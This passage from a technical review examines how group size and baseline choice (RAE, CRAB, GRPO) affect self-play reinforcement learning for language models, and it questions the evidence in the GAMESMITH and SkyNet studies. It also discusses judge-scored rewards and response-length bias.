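Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the group size under two baselines in *GAMESMITH*. Language models played two-player text games against themselves, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training set contained 336 game variants from 29 families. Before this stage, the models had learned from games that a larger model played against itself.

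One baseline, RAE, is a running average of past results, kept separately for each variant and each player's position in the turn order. The other, CRAB, combines results from the current batch with a prediction based on the rules and size of the game:

baseline = (n × average of the other n episodes + 4 × prediction) / (n + 4)

If the model plays a variant five times in a batch, n is 4 and the two parts get equal weight. If it plays only once, n is 0 and the baseline is the prediction alone. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on 13 reasoning benchmarks.

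| Model | Before self-play | RAE, 5 episodes | RAE, 1 episode | CRAB, 5 episodes | CRAB, 1 episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 62.7 | 63.4 | 64.9 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 47.9 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 48.8 | 48.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.7 | 65.4 | 65.3 |

CRAB's scores changed by at most 0.3 points. Li and colleagues conclude that RAE is sensitive to group size, but the evidence comes mainly from Mistral-Nemo, where RAE's score fell by 1.8 points. Its score rose by 0.7 on Qwen3-4B and fell by only 0.2 on each of the other two models. Each score comes from one training run. When the researchers repeated the evaluation of three Qwen3-4B models, the averages were within 0.4 points of the originals, so changes of 0.2 or 0.3 are too small to interpret.

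The comparison also changes the number of variants in each batch. Both settings used 128 decisions per update, so playing each variant once covered five times as many variants, which could have compensated for noisier baselines. The researchers reported scores from selected checkpoints, so the scores don't show the full course of training. On Qwen3-4B, RAE peaked early and then spent most of the run below its starting score at both group sizes.

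Separate measurements show why CRAB can do without a group. Early in training, the average of the four other episodes estimated the expected result with a mean squared error of 0.233. The error was 0.148 for the prediction alone and 0.093 for the two combined. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.24, 0.19 and 0.15 in win probability. Information from hundreds of other games was therefore more useful than four more results from the same game, although using both was best.

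### Four episodes or thirty-two

Haile (2026), in *SkyNet*, reports much greater instability with few self-play episodes per training iteration. The experiments used Skyjo, a card game with hidden cards, and two versions of MuZero, a system that learns a model of the game and uses it to search ahead. With four episodes, win rates against hand-written opponents moved between 0.25 and 0.875 from one evaluation to the next. With 32, the standard deviation of the win rates was about 0.074 for both versions.

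But Haile also changed two other things. The agent began playing 30 per cent of its games against earlier versions of itself, which can keep it from cycling through the same strategies, and the number of simulated continuations per move rose from 200 to 600 during training. Any of the three changes could have made training steadier. Using 32 episodes also makes the training data more varied, so any benefit might not come from better averages.

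Some of the early swings in win rate may have been noise in the evaluations. Both 0.25 and 0.875 are multiples of 1/8, as they would be if each evaluation used eight games. With eight games, the measured win rate of a player whose true win rate stayed at 0.6 would have a standard error of 0.17, so it could swing widely without any change in skill. *SkyNet* is better evidence that training on little data can be unreliable than that 32 episodes are enough.

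### When a judge supplies the reward

The result with groups of two depends partly on how a right-or-wrong reward handles ties. If two answers are equally good, a checker gives both the same mark and the model learns nothing from the pair. A judge that scores text rarely gives two answers identical scores, and GRPO turns even a meaningless difference into advantages of +1 and −1, which adds noise. Leave-one-out advantages would stay close to zero whenever the judge's scores were close. Developers who prefer GRPO could instead discard pairs whose scores differ by less than a chosen margin.

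*GAMESMITH* plays each game once. The equivalent for judged text is to sample one response per prompt, which works only if the judge scores responses individually. A model could then predict the expected score from the prompt, and that prediction would serve as the baseline. When the reward is a win rate, it depends on the opponents, so at least one other response is needed for comparison. A better prediction of the baseline would not remove the noise from that comparison.

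Group baselines remove judge error that is the same for every response to a prompt. If the judge overrates every response by 0.1, the rewards and their average both rise by 0.1, and the advantages stay the same. Group baselines don't remove a judge's preference for longer responses, whatever the group size.

GRPO's loss can also affect length because its usual form averages over the tokens of each response. For the same negative advantage, each token in an 800-token response gets half the weight of a token in a 400-token response, so training discourages long losing responses less per token. Among winning responses, this averaging favours short ones. Both effects occur at any group size, so the growth in length depends on which responses win and lose as well as on G.
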